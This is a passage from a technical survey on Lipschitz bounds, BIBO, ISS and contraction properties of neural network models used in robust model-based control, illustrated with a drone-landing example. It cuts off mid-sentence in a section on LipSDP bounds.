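# Lipschitz continuity and bounded-input bounded-output stability of neural models in robust model-based control

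## Neural models in feedback control, and the two properties

Robust model-based control uses a mathematical model to steer a physical system, and guarantees the result even though the model is wrong by some limited amount. The model used to be a few physics equations with some constants fitted to measurements. Increasingly, it is wholly or partly a neural network. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) count 182 papers on combining machine learning with control in one annual conference's sessions on the subject since 2016.

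A neural network can capture effects that we don't know how to write as a formula, but we can't predict from its weights how it will respond to an input unlike its training data. Two properties, both much older than neural networks, partly compensate for this unpredictability. Lipschitz continuity limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability means that a system's output stays bounded as long as its input does.

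### A drone near the ground

When a feedback controller lands a four-rotor drone on a table, the drone is the plant, the physical system being controlled. Its state consists of its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, which together with future inputs determine its future motion. Its inputs are the four motor speeds. The controller measures the state many times a second and computes new motor speeds from each measurement, so the drone's motion affects the motor speeds, which in turn affect its motion. A model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and input.

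Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, built a controller for exactly this task. Their model starts from Newton's law:

mass × acceleration = weight + rotor thrust + air force

A drone's weight and thrust are easy to calculate, but the force from the air is harder, because near the ground the rotors' downwash adds lift and reduces drag. Formulas for this ground effect assume a steady airflow, and the air under a landing drone is rarely steady. Shi and colleagues kept the physical model for weight and thrust, and trained a network on 350 seconds of flight data to predict only the force from the air. A network that learns only what a known physical model leaves out is called a residual model. With this network in the control loop, the height error at landing fell from 13 cm to zero. Schoellig and colleagues write learned models in general as the sum of a physical part and a learned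 part, and set the physical part to zero when no physical model is available.

### What robust control promises

A robust controller guarantees a specification, such as "the drone ends up within 5 cm of its planned height", for every plant within a stated distance of the model. According to the lecture slides *Stability, Robustness and Performance*, the engineer has to check stability for a whole set of systems.

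Some invented numbers show how such a promise works. Suppose the network's prediction of the vertical force is never wrong by more than 0.5 newtons. Leaving aside a complication about the motor speeds, the vertical error in the controller of Shi and colleagues then obeys

m · ds/dt = −K·s + ε

Here m is the mass, ε is the error in the predicted force, and s is the velocity error plus Λ times the height error. The designer chooses the positive numbers K and Λ. With K = 5 newtons per metre per second, s settles to within 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 metres per second. With Λ = 2 per second, the height error settles to within 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 metres.

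The calculation used only the size of ε, so the 5 cm figure holds whether the force error comes from a worn propeller, a draught from an open window or anything else, provided it stays under 0.5 newtons. However, the calculation does not produce the 0.5 newton limit. Shi and colleagues assume a bound on the learning error, and support it with the general observation that networks do well on data that resemble their training data. Much of the work in this field replaces that kind of assumption with something firmer.

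Learned models are widely used in model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller measures the state and searches over sequences of future inputs, perhaps the next 20. It uses the model to predict how the plant would respond to each candidate sequence, and looks for the one with the lowest cost that satisfies the constraints, such as a minimum height. The controller applies the first input of the best sequence, discards the rest, and repeats the process from the next measurement. Prediction is unusually difficult in this setting because, from the second step on, the model's input includes its own earlier predictions, and the search can try inputs that no pilot ever flew.

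### Measuring a signal

Both properties compare the sizes of signals, where a signal is the whole course of a quantity over time. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese describe several ways to measure that size in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, and two matter most here. The peak norm is the largest magnitude that the signal reaches (strictly, the smallest bound that its magnitude never exceeds). The energy norm is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The signal 3, −4, 0, 0, 0, … has a peak norm of 4 and an energy norm of 5. A signal that stays at 1 forever has a peak norm of 1 and an infinite energy norm. The peak norm suits limits on amplitude, such as the top speed of a motor. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, in *Input–Output Stability*, recommend the energy norm where energy is the constraint.

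Whether a system is stable can depend on the norm used to measure its signals, so a claim of stability is incomplete without the norm. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a system whose output, at every time, equals the very first input value. If the input is a single pulse of height 1 at time zero, the output is 1 forever. The output has the same peak norm as the input, but its energy norm is infinite while the input's is 1. The system is therefore stable in the peak norm and unstable in the energy norm.

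### The Lipschitz constant of a function

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for every pair of inputs a and b

The double bars mean a vector's size, usually its Euclidean length. Suppose the drone's network predicts an extra lift of 2.0 newtons at a height of 20 cm and 1.4 newtons at 25 cm, with everything else equal. The output changes by 0.6 newtons over 0.05 metres, a ratio of 12 newtons per metre, so L is at least 12. If no other pair of inputs gives a larger ratio, L is exactly 12, and a 2 cm error in the height sensor can shift the predicted force by at most 0.24 newtons.

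The Lipschitz constant depends on the units. With height in centimetres, the same network has a constant of 0.12. When the input mixes metres with metres per second, as a drone's state does, any claim about the constant has to include the scaling of each component.

A Lipschitz bound is a proved upper limit on L. If L is 12, then 15 and 400 are both valid bounds, though 400 is less useful. A guarantee needs such a bound because testing pairs of inputs can only show that L is at least some value. Usage varies in the literature. Shi and colleagues reserve "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest value that satisfies the inequality, while *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls a function γ-Lipschitz for any γ that satisfies it.

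Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = x², the ratio |f(a) − f(b)|/|a − b| equals |a + b|, which grows without limit, although L = 6 is correct if x stays between −3 and 3. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, every feedforward network (one that passes its input through a finite number of layers, without loops) has a finite L if its activation functions do, and common ones such as ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1. It therefore means very little to call such a network "Lipschitz continuous" without saying how large the constant is and whether anyone has proved a bound on it.

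### BIBO stability of a system

A system turns a whole input signal into a whole output signal, and it may have memory. It is BIBO stable if every input signal with a finite peak produces an output signal with a finite peak. Consider

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + u(k)

with the output y starting at zero and an input u that never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. The output can never pass 5, because even from 5 the next value is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. Now replace 0.9 by 1. The system adds up its inputs, and a constant input of 0.1 carries the output past any limit.

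The height of a drone is closer to the second case. A thrust that exceeds the weight by a constant 0.1 newtons makes the drone climb for as long as the batteries last. An accurate model from thrust to height is therefore not BIBO stable, and forcing it to be would make it wrong. The residual model, which predicts only the aerodynamic force, is a much better candidate for BIBO stability.

Textbooks define BIBO stability differently. Dahleh and colleagues require more than a bounded output for every bounded input. The peak of the output must be at most C times the peak of the input, with the same finite C for every input. The smallest such C is the system's gain in the peak norm. The two definitions are equivalent for linear systems, as Anderson notes in *Dynamic Controllers*, but not for nonlinear ones. For example, the system y(k) = u(k)² produces a bounded output for every bounded input,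 but it multiplies a constant input of 10 by 10 and a constant input of 1,000 by 1,000, so no single C works for every input.

BIBO stability also does not limit a system's internal state. In a linear example from Dahleh and colleagues, the output is the difference between two internal states. Under a constant input, both states grow exponentially by the same amount, but the growth cancels in the output, and the system is BIBO stable. A recurrent network, which carries hidden values from one time step to the next, could behave the same way until the numbers overflow. This is one reason engineers often prefer input-to-state stability, which also limits the state.

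### The linear test, and why networks have none

For linear systems whose rules do not change over time, a simple test settles the question. Feed in a single pulse of height 1, followed by zeros, and record the output h(0), h(1), h(2), and so on. This record is the impulse response. Any other input is a series of scaled and delayed pulses, so the output is

y(k) = h(0)·u(k) + h(1)·u(k−1) + h(2)·u(k−2) + …

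The peak of the output is then at most the sum |h(0)| + |h(1)| + |h(2)| + … times the peak of the input. If the sum is finite, the system is BIBO stable. The converse also holds, because an input of +1s and −1s whose signs match the values of h they multiply makes every term positive and brings the output arbitrarily close to the sum. The sum is therefore exactly the system's gain in the peak norm.

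For example, the magnitudes of the impulse response 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, … add up to 2. A constant input of 1 produces an output that settles at about 0.67, while an input that alternates between +1 and −1 produces an output that approaches 2 in magnitude. An engineer who tried only constant inputs would estimate the gain at a third of its true value.

In *A Note on BIBO Stability*, Unser (2020) showed that many textbooks get the continuous-time version of this test wrong. They require the impulse response to be a function with a finite absolute integral. This wrongly excludes the system that passes its input through unchanged, whose impulse response is an infinitely narrow spike rather than a function. In discrete time, the usual setting for learned models, the test is correct.

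There is no comparable test for a network with memory. The linear test works because the response to one pulse determines the response to everything else. A network's response to a pulse of 1 does not determine its response to a pulse of 2, or to two pulses in a row. Dahleh and colleagues give a small nonlinear system that shows how badly this can go:

dx/dt = −x + e^(x·u), with output x

When x starts at 0, it settles at 1 if the input u is held at 0 and at about 1.6 if u is held at 0.3. If u is held at 0.4, the right-hand side is positive for every x, so the output grows without bound. Tests with constant inputs up to 0.3 would not have revealed this.

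A feedforward network with Lipschitz constant L is BIBO stable on its own, because the size of its output is at most the size of its output at zero plus L times the size of the input. Stability is no longer guaranteed when the output is fed back as the next input, as it is in MPC. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 from one state to the next, two predictions that start 1 mm apart can be 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 mm apart after 50 steps.

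A low training error guarantees neither property. The usual objective averages the squared error over recorded data points, which does not limit how steep the network can be between or beyond those points. The objective also covers only one-step predictions, so the output of a model with tiny one-step errors can still grow without bound when its predictions are fed back as inputs.

### Where the pairing comes from

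Teel and colleagues trace input-output stability to the feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed in 1927, and to the methods that Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode worked out at Bell Telephone Laboratories over the next two decades. With Nyquist's criterion, an engineer can use a curve taken directly from measurements to determine whether a linear feedback loop is stable, even if the system is too complicated to analyse.

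Nothing as good existed for nonlinear loops, and one early response was to assume less about the nonlinear part. *A Nonlinear Integral Equation from the Theory of Servomechanisms* (1961), also from Bell Labs, argues that the classical approach, which specifies the nonlinear element exactly, lacks generality and tends to yield more information than is needed. The paper assumes only that the element satisfies a Lipschitz condition and gives zero output for zero input.

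Irwin Sandberg, at the same laboratory, studied conditions that keep a loop's output bounded. In *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* he complained that existing methods had not produced a definitive theory for even the simplest nonlinear, time-varying loops. His note *A Condition for the L∞-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), where L∞ denotes the peak norm, calls a loop stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output whatever the initial state, and gives a sufficient condition for loops with one nonlinear element. *On the Boundedness of Solutions of Nonlinear Integral Equations* (1965) treats equations for systems with any finite number of such elements and derives from them a Nyquist-style condition for what Sandberg called "bounded-input implies bounded-output stability".

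Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the open loop, meaning the components before they are connected in a loop, that would make the closed loop both bounded and continuous. By his first theorem, now known as the small-gain theorem, the closed loop is bounded if the gain around the open loop is less than one. He then obtained matching results for continuity using incremental gain, the Lipschitz constant of a whole system. These are useful because a bounded loop can still jump to quite different behaviour after a tiny disturbance.

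The conditions require only rough information about each component, which Teel and colleagues regard as the strength of the approach. This also makes the conditions usable for a network with ten thousand weights, provided someone can prove a bound on the network's gain. Control theorists were slow to see the value of this for robustness. Zames's paper had had little influence on robustness work by 1975, and the small-gain theorem became a central tool of robust control only after that.

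## Deciding which property the controller needs

A bound on a network is useful only if it is clear which function it bounds, and a model with memory involves two. The one-step map takes the current state and input to the next state. The input-output map takes a whole input signal to a whole output signal by applying the one-step map repeatedly from a fixed starting state. A different starting state gives a different input-output map, which is why *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) includes the starting state in the map's symbol.

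The term "Lipschitz" is applied to two different maps. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) uses it for the map from one state to the next. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) uses it for the map from input signal to output signal. A model can satisfy a bound on one of these maps while the other behaves very badly.

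### Three small systems

Write x for the state, x⁺ for the next state and u for the input, and let the output be the state itself. The system

x⁺ = 1.1x + u

has a perfectly tame one-step map. Changing x by 1 changes the next state by 1.1, and changing u by 1 changes it by 1. But from x = 0, a constant input of 0.1 produces 0.1, 0.21, 0.331 and so on, and the state passes 116 after 50 steps. The system is not BIBO stable, and no amount of care in proving the one-step Lipschitz constant will make it so.

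The system

x⁺ = tanh(2x + u)

has the opposite fault. Its state can't leave the interval from −1 to 1, so it is BIBO stable. Now start it at x = 0, apply an input of +0.001 for one step, and apply zero from then on. The state roughly doubles at each step until the tanh flattens out, and after 15 steps it sits at about 0.96 and stays there. A first input of −0.001 sends it to about −0.96 instead. Two input signals that never differ by more than 0.002 have produced outputs that differ by 1.9. A first input of one millionth would have had the same effect ten steps later, so no finite constant limits the ratio. Anyone who used this model to predict a plant from slightly noisy measurements would get the sign of the answer by luck.

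The third system, y = u², is BIBO stable but has no global Lipschitz constant and no finite gain. Teel and colleagues address this by making the gain a function of the input's peak instead of a number. For y = u², an input of peak r gives an output of peak at most r².

### Gain and incremental gain

A system's gain is the smallest γ for which the output is never larger than γ times the input, in a stated signal norm. Its incremental gain is the smallest γ for which

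‖y_a − y_b‖ ≤ γ · ‖u_a − u_b‖ for every pair of input signals

with both runs starting from the same state. This is the Lipschitz constant of the input-output map.

In a linear system, the difference between two outputs is the system's output for the difference between the two inputs, so the two gains are equal. In a nonlinear system they can differ greatly. The output of y = u·sin(u) is never larger in magnitude than its input, so the gain is 1. But at u = 200π ≈ 628.32 the output is 0, and raising u by 0.01 raises the output by 6.28, a ratio of 628. Larger values of u can give even larger ratios.

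Most classical nonlinear theory concerns behaviour relative to zero input. According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021), requiring a property at every input gives much stronger results, often comparable to those for linear systems. A controller that follows a moving reference needs a property that holds at every input. *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) points out that an ordinary energy gain guarantees performance only with respect to the origin. It therefore cannot guarantee that the plant tracks a reference or rejects disturbances while doing so.

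A finite incremental gain in the peak norm gives BIBO stability, provided the response to zero input is bounded. Call that response y₀ and compare it with the response y to any other input u:

‖y‖ ≤ ‖y₀‖ + ‖y − y₀‖ ≤ ‖y₀‖ + γ · ‖u‖

If a force model outputs at most 0.3 newtons at zero input, and γ is 2 newtons per metre per second, then inputs of up to 1.5 metres per second can't produce more than 3.3 newtons.

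The condition on y₀ is easy to forget. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the example

x(k+1) = x(k)/2 − k/2 − 1

Two copies of this system halve the distance between them at every step, but a state that starts at zero runs 0, −1, −2, −3 and keeps decreasing without bound. This happens because the system depends explicitly on the time k, so a model that takes a clock reading or a slow drift term as an argument needs a separate check for boundedness.

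### Why an energy bound is not enough

Several methods for building dynamic networks guarantee a bound on the incremental gain in the energy norm. For example, the networks in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) can satisfy any such bound that the designer prescribes. This kind of bound is not a limit on the output's peak, though it is easily mistaken for one.

Suppose the bound is γ, the output is zero for zero input, and the input never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The energy norm of the input over steps 0 to T is then at most √(T+1). The last output value can't exceed the energy norm of the whole output up to that point, so

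|y(T)| ≤ γ · √(T+1)

With γ = 2 and 50 steps a second, the bound after ten minutes (30,000 steps) is about 346, and it keeps growing.

A system can have a finite incremental energy gain and still produce an unbounded output from a bounded input. One example is a system that adds up its input over consecutive blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64, … steps. At the end of each block it outputs the block's sum divided by the square root of the block's length, and it outputs zero at all other times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that output is at most the sum of the squared inputs in the block. The energy gain is therefore 1, and since the system is linear, so is the incremental energy gain. But a constant input of 1 produces outputs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at the ends of the blocks.

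One remedy is to work in the peak norm from the start. *Polyhedral Estimation of L-1 and L-infinity Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems* (2022) develops conditions for bounding the incremental gain in that norm. The more common remedy is to bound the state first, then use that bound to bound the output.

### Bounds on the state: ISS and δISS

The state-based properties form a chain, in which each arrow means "guarantees" and each carries a side condition:

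contraction → δISS → ISS → BIBO stability

Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the weakest of the three state properties. A system is ISS if, for every starting state and input,

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |u| so far)

Here β decays to zero as k grows, γ is an increasing function, and both are zero when their size argument is zero. For x⁺ = 0.9x + u, the bound is 0.9ᵏ·|x(0)| + 10·(largest |u|). If the state starts at 20 and the inputs have magnitude at most 0.5, the bound after 50 steps is about 5.1, of which 5 comes from the input.

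Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and outside disturbances into one disturbance term and use input-to-state stability (ISS) to describe its effect on the plant's state. Sontag explains in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that two ISS systems connected in series form another ISS system, so an engineer can check a chain of components one at a time. The usual way to prove ISS is to find a measure of the state's size that falls whenever the state is large compared with the input. For x⁺ = 0.9x + u, |x| works because it falls whenever |x| is more than 10 times |u|.

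Sontag treats ISS as a qualitative property, without requiring values for the gains. A robust controller needs those values, because knowing that the model is ISS doesn't help with a 5 cm specification unless β and γ are also known.

Stability at zero input does not guarantee ISS. Sontag's example is

dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u

With u = 0, the state returns to zero from anywhere. But arctan never exceeds about 1.571, so a larger constant input can outweigh the restoring term. The state settles near 14 when u is held at 1.5, but grows without bound when u is held at 1.6. A neural model whose restoring term passes through a saturating layer can have the same weakness. *Stability and stabilization* describes a worse case, in which the state returns to zero without input but a constant input of 1 drives it to infinity in finite time.

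Teel and colleagues give conditions that rule out this problem for differential equations. If the state decays exponentially to zero from every initial state when the input is zero, the right-hand side has globally bounded derivatives, and the output grows at most linearly with the state and input, then the system has finite gain in both the peak norm and the energy norm when started at zero. The arctan system doesn't meet these conditions because its state approaches zero from far away at a limited speed, not exponentially.

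ISS guarantees BIBO stability when the output is a continuous function of the state and input, since a bounded state and input then give a bounded output. The reverse is not true, since the system x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) is BIBO stable but not ISS. If it starts at 0.001 with zero input, its state goes to 0.96 instead of returning to zero.

Incremental ISS (δISS) applies the same kind of bound to the difference between two trajectories:

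|x_a(k) − x_b(k)| ≤ β(|x_a(0) − x_b(0)|, k) + γ(largest |u_a − u_b| so far)

δISS is the natural property for comparing a predicted trajectory with a disturbed one. It also matters for recurrent networks because their hidden state usually has no physical meaning, as Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) note in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*. Nobody can measure that state, so every simulation starts from a guess, and under δISS the effect of a bad guess fades.

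Bonassi and colleagues state that every δISS system is ISS. This holds if a zero state with zero input stays at zero, but bias terms in a network usually break that condition. For example, the system x⁺ = 0.5x + 1 + u is δISS but not ISS, because with no input its state climbs from zero toward 2. Measuring the state from its resting point, which is 2 in this example, fixes the problem.

ISS does not guarantee δISS. In the system x⁺ = tanh(u·x), the state decays to zero when |u| ≤ 1. Under larger inputs, the state's magnitude stays below 1 after the first step, and therefore below the input's peak, so the ISS bound holds with γ(r) = r. But with u held at 2, trajectories starting at +0.001 and −0.001 settle at about +0.96 and −0.96, so the system is not δISS.

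### How contraction restores the peak bound

A system is contracting if two copies that receive the same input satisfy

|x_a(k) − x_b(k)| ≤ K · αᵏ · |x_a(0) − x_b(0)| with α below 1

for every input, with the same K and α. For smooth discrete-time systems, Tran and colleagues prove that the usual differential test for contraction is equivalent to this exponential forgetting. Merely forgetting is not enough. In their example x⁺ = x/√(x² + 1), every trajectory goes to zero, but one that starts at 1 needs 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.01.

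If the one-step map has a Lipschitz constant ρ below 1 with respect to the state, the system is contracting with K = 1 and α = ρ. A constant above 1 proves nothing either way. Take a system with two states, based on a matrix that Manchester and colleagues use for another purpose:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0

Its one-step Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is about 2.06, because a change of 1 in x₂ changes the next x₁ by 2. After the first step, the difference between any two trajectories halves at each step, so the system is contracting with α = 0.5 and K of about 4.1. Weighting x₂ eight times as heavily in the norm lowers the one-step constant to 0.56, so rescaling the state is sometimes enough to show that a network that looks expansive is contracting.

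Contraction compares runs with the same input. To compare different inputs, add one assumption: changing the input by 1 changes the next state by at most ℓ. Take two input signals that never differ by more than d, and turn one into the other by replacing one time step at a time. Each replacement moves the following state by at most ℓ·d, and that displacement then fades like K·αᵏ. Adding up all the displacements gives

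|x_a(k) − x_b(k)| ≤ K · αᵏ · |x_a(0) − x_b(0)| + K·ℓ/(1 − α) · d

which is δISS with an explicit incremental gain in the peak norm. With K = 1, α = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.5 the gain is 5, and with K = 3 it is 15. Davydov and Bullo give the continuous-time counterpart, ℓ/c, where c is the rate of contraction.

This bound does not grow with time, so it establishes BIBO stability, which the energy-norm bound alone did not. The networks of Revay and colleagues are contracting as well as bounded in energy gain, so they are also BIBO stable. However, the designer's prescribed γ is not the peak bound. To get a peak bound from this argument, the designer has to extract K, α and ℓ from the trained network.

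### When the output layer saturates

Suppose a residual model of the force from the air under a drone ends in a layer that computes 20·tanh(·) newtons. The model is BIBO stable with a bound of 20 newtons, whatever its weights. Clipping the output of any program would give the same guarantee. A standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations also keeps every hidden-state trajectory bounded, but Manchester and colleagues point out that these trajectories can be chaotic, so nearby ones separate rapidly.

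A model without saturation can produce unbounded output from bounded input, and BIBO stability rules this out. *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics* (2022) reports this failure in a trained model that received new step inputs.

Either way, the bound must be small enough for the task. In the landing example, a limit of 0.5 newtons on the force error kept the height error within 5 cm. If the best available limit were 20 newtons, the same calculation would give a height error of up to 2 metres. That guarantee would be valid but too loose for landing a drone on a table.

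### When the plant itself is unstable

Training a model under a stability constraint makes sense only if the plant has that stability in open loop (without a controller). Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) describe this as a limitation of the approach in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*. They add that conservative constraints can exclude the parameters that describe the plant well.

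This matters even when the plant isn't violently unstable. Davydov and Bullo observe that a system can't be contracting if it behaves the same wherever it starts. Two drones hovering far from the ground, one 10 cm above the other, stay 10 cm apart if they receive the same thrust. A contracting model of height would predict that they drift together.

One option is to stabilize the plant first and then learn a model of the stabilized system. For the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u, applying u = −0.3x + v, where v is the new input, gives x⁺ = 0.8x + v. This system is contracting with a peak gain of 5, and the model only has to describe how v affects x. Low-level controllers already stabilize many robots, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes. Every later claim about the stabilized system depends on the inner controller, including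 its actuator limits. If u can't exceed 1 in magnitude, no controller can bring the state back from beyond 10, since at x = 10 even u = −1 gives 1.1 × 10 − 1 = 10.

The model can also be unstable if some feedback stabilizes it. In *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022) construct a network that guarantees such feedback exists. Ravasio and colleagues start from a trained recurrent network and design feedback that makes the closed loop δISS, whether or not the network itself is δISS.

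A residual model avoids most of the difficulty because the physical part represents the unstable dynamics, and only the network's Lipschitz constant needs a bound. Let the plant be x⁺ = 1.1x + u + r(x), where the network r has Lipschitz constant L. Under the same feedback, the closed loop has a one-step constant of at most 0.8 + L, so it remains contracting for any L below 0.2. With L = 0.1, the bound on the peak gain doubles from 5 to 10. Reducing L further is worthwhile only if the network can still fit the data.

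If no global claim is true, a claim on a region may be. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + x² + u

For x between −0.2 and 0.2 the slope is at most 0.9, so the system is contracting as long as the state stays in that interval. The input could push it out. From inside the interval, the next state is at most 0.1 + 0.04 + |u| in magnitude, so the state stays inside if |u| never exceeds 0.06. Under that condition, the incremental peak gain is 10. There is little room to relax this limit, because a constant input of 0.06 brings the state from zero up to 0.2, while at 0.07 the system has no resting point and the state grows without limit.

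Davydov and Bullo say that the hard part of local contraction is finding a region that trajectories never leave, and this is also true for neural models. Ravasio and colleagues' design conditions assign each activation function a number of at least 1. Raising this number makes the conditions easier to satisfy but shrinks the region in which the result holds. Under mild assumptions, a small enough region always works. They argue that global stability is often unnecessary because physical systems operate within saturation limits. *Improved Small-Signal L2 Gain Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) also bounds the energy gain on a limited region around the origin, which it divides into triangles.

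The restriction can also apply to the input alone. *Input-restricted stability of continuous and discrete time nonlinear feedback systems*, by Hilborne, Lanzon and Khong, defines stability for a stated set of input signals. They argue that engineers often know the largest value or energy an input can have, so proving stability for every possible signal is wasted effort. In one example, their proof that a loop is stable covers only external inputs whose energy stays below a threshold.

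A controller that relies on such a claim has to enforce its conditions. MPC can constrain its own commands to |u| ≤ 0.06, but it can't constrain the wind. If a gust can add 0.02 to the input, the commands have to stay within ±0.04.

### Matching the property to the use

A Lipschitz bound on the one-step map is enough for a model that predicts one step from a fresh measurement, but a simulation that runs for an hour from a guessed hidden state needs contraction and a Lipschitz bound with respect to the input.

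MPC is in between, because its predictions are short but it repeats them indefinitely. Over a horizon of 20 steps, a one-step constant of 1.1 can magnify an initial error by up to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, which may be tolerable, while a constant of 1.3 can magnify it by up to 190. To guarantee constraints over unlimited time, the designer needs a set that the prediction error never leaves, and closed-loop δISS provides one.

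For an uncertain block inside a feedback loop, the gain is enough if the signals only have to stay bounded. If a small disturbance must also have a small effect, the loop needs incremental gains. All the gains around the loop must use the same signal norm.

| Use of the model | Property needed | Numbers to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction from a measured state | Lipschitz bound on the one-step map, over the operating region | The bound, with norms and units |
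| Long simulation from a guessed state | Contraction and a Lipschitz bound in the input, plus a bounded zero-input response | K, α, ℓ and the peak of the zero-input response |
| MPC, short horizon, no long-term guarantee | Lipschitz bound on the one-step map | The bound raised to the power of the horizon length |
| MPC with guaranteed constraints | δISS of the model, or of the model under a stabilizing feedback, on the constraint region | β, γ, and the region and inputs for which they hold |
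| Uncertain block in a loop, signals must stay bounded | Finite gain | The gain, in the norm used for the rest of the loop |
| Uncertain block in a loop, small disturbances must have small effects | Finite incremental gain | The incremental gain, in the norm used for the rest of the loop |

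## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

In an earlier example, a feedback loop stayed contracting as long as the residual network inside it had a Lipschitz constant below 0.2. Suppose that network now exists, its weights are final, and someone has to prove that it meets the limit. With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = W₁ · φ(W₀·x + b₀) + b₁

where W₀ and W₁ are weight matrices, b₀ and b₁ are constant offsets called biases, and φ applies the activation function to each component separately. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. All norms in this section are Euclidean.

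### Multiplying the layers

The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices:

L ≤ ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · …

To prove it, we follow two inputs a and b through the network. The bias cancels, so after the first matrix they differ by W₀(a − b), which is at most ‖W₀‖ times as long as a − b. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they can't increase the difference in any component, and therefore can't lengthen the difference vector. The next matrix stretches it by at most a factor of ‖W₁‖, and the same argument applies to each remaining layer.

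The proof requires an activation whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. SiLU (x times the sigmoid of x) has a maximum slope of about 1.1, so each SiLU layer multiplies the bound by about 1.1, and ten layers multiply it by about 2.6. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) corrects the constants for some common activations, so these values are worth checking rather than copying.

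The product takes very little computation, so it suits cases where the bound has to be recomputed often. Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2025) use it for a four-legged robot in *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning*. A network with three layers of 128 neurons helps estimate the part of the robot's state that its sensors don't measure, and the estimate is contracting if the network's Lipschitz constant plus the norm of a linear part stays below 1. They compute the product during training and penalize any violation of this condition.

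The price is looseness, which a network with two hidden neurons shows well:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units might have first-layer weights (1, 1), second-layer weights (1, −1), and zero biases. Its output is always 0, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0, but each weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. A change in x moves the hidden values in the direction (1, 1). The second layer cancels changes in that direction and stretches changes in the direction (1, −1) by √2. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that each layer's output changes in the direction the next layer stretches most.

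### A constraint for each neuron

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that keeps track of directions.

Let δx be the difference between two inputs, δvᵢ the resulting difference in the value that enters neuron i, and δhᵢ the difference in the value that leaves it. If the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, δhᵢ lies between 0 and δvᵢ, so

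δhᵢ · (δvᵢ − δhᵢ) ≥ 0

Give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0, and suppose we can find multipliers and a number ρ for which

‖W₁·δh‖² − ρ·‖δx‖² + 2·Σ tᵢ·δhᵢ·(δvᵢ − δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors δx and δh, with δv = W₀·δx. In the real network the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together can't be positive. The output difference is therefore at most √ρ times the input difference, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

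The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in δx and δh. With T as the diagonal matrix of multipliers, it is never positive exactly when the matrix

[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue (the semicolon separates the two block rows). The matrix depends linearly on ρ and T, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and standard solvers can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it. Minimizing a linear quantity under such a condition is called semidefinite programming, hence the SDP in the name.

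For the two-neuron network, setting both multipliers and ρ to 1 reduces the left-hand side to −(δx − δh₁ − δh₂)², which is never positive, so the bound is 1. No other multipliers can give a smaller bound, because the constraints permit δh₁ = δx and δh₂ = 0, as if one neuron were on and the other off, and the output then changes by δx.

That can't happen in this network, because both neurons receive the same input and switch together. LipSDP doesn't account for this because the biases don't appear in the matrix, so its bound has to hold for every network with the same weights. One such network is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so a method that ignores the biases can't give a bound below 1 for the original network.

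Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a variant, LipSDP-Network, that adds a constraint for every pair of neurons. They present it as the most accurate version, but it is wrong. Its pair constraint is

(δh₁ − δh₂) · ((δv₁ − δv₂) − (δh₁ − δh₂)) ≥ 0

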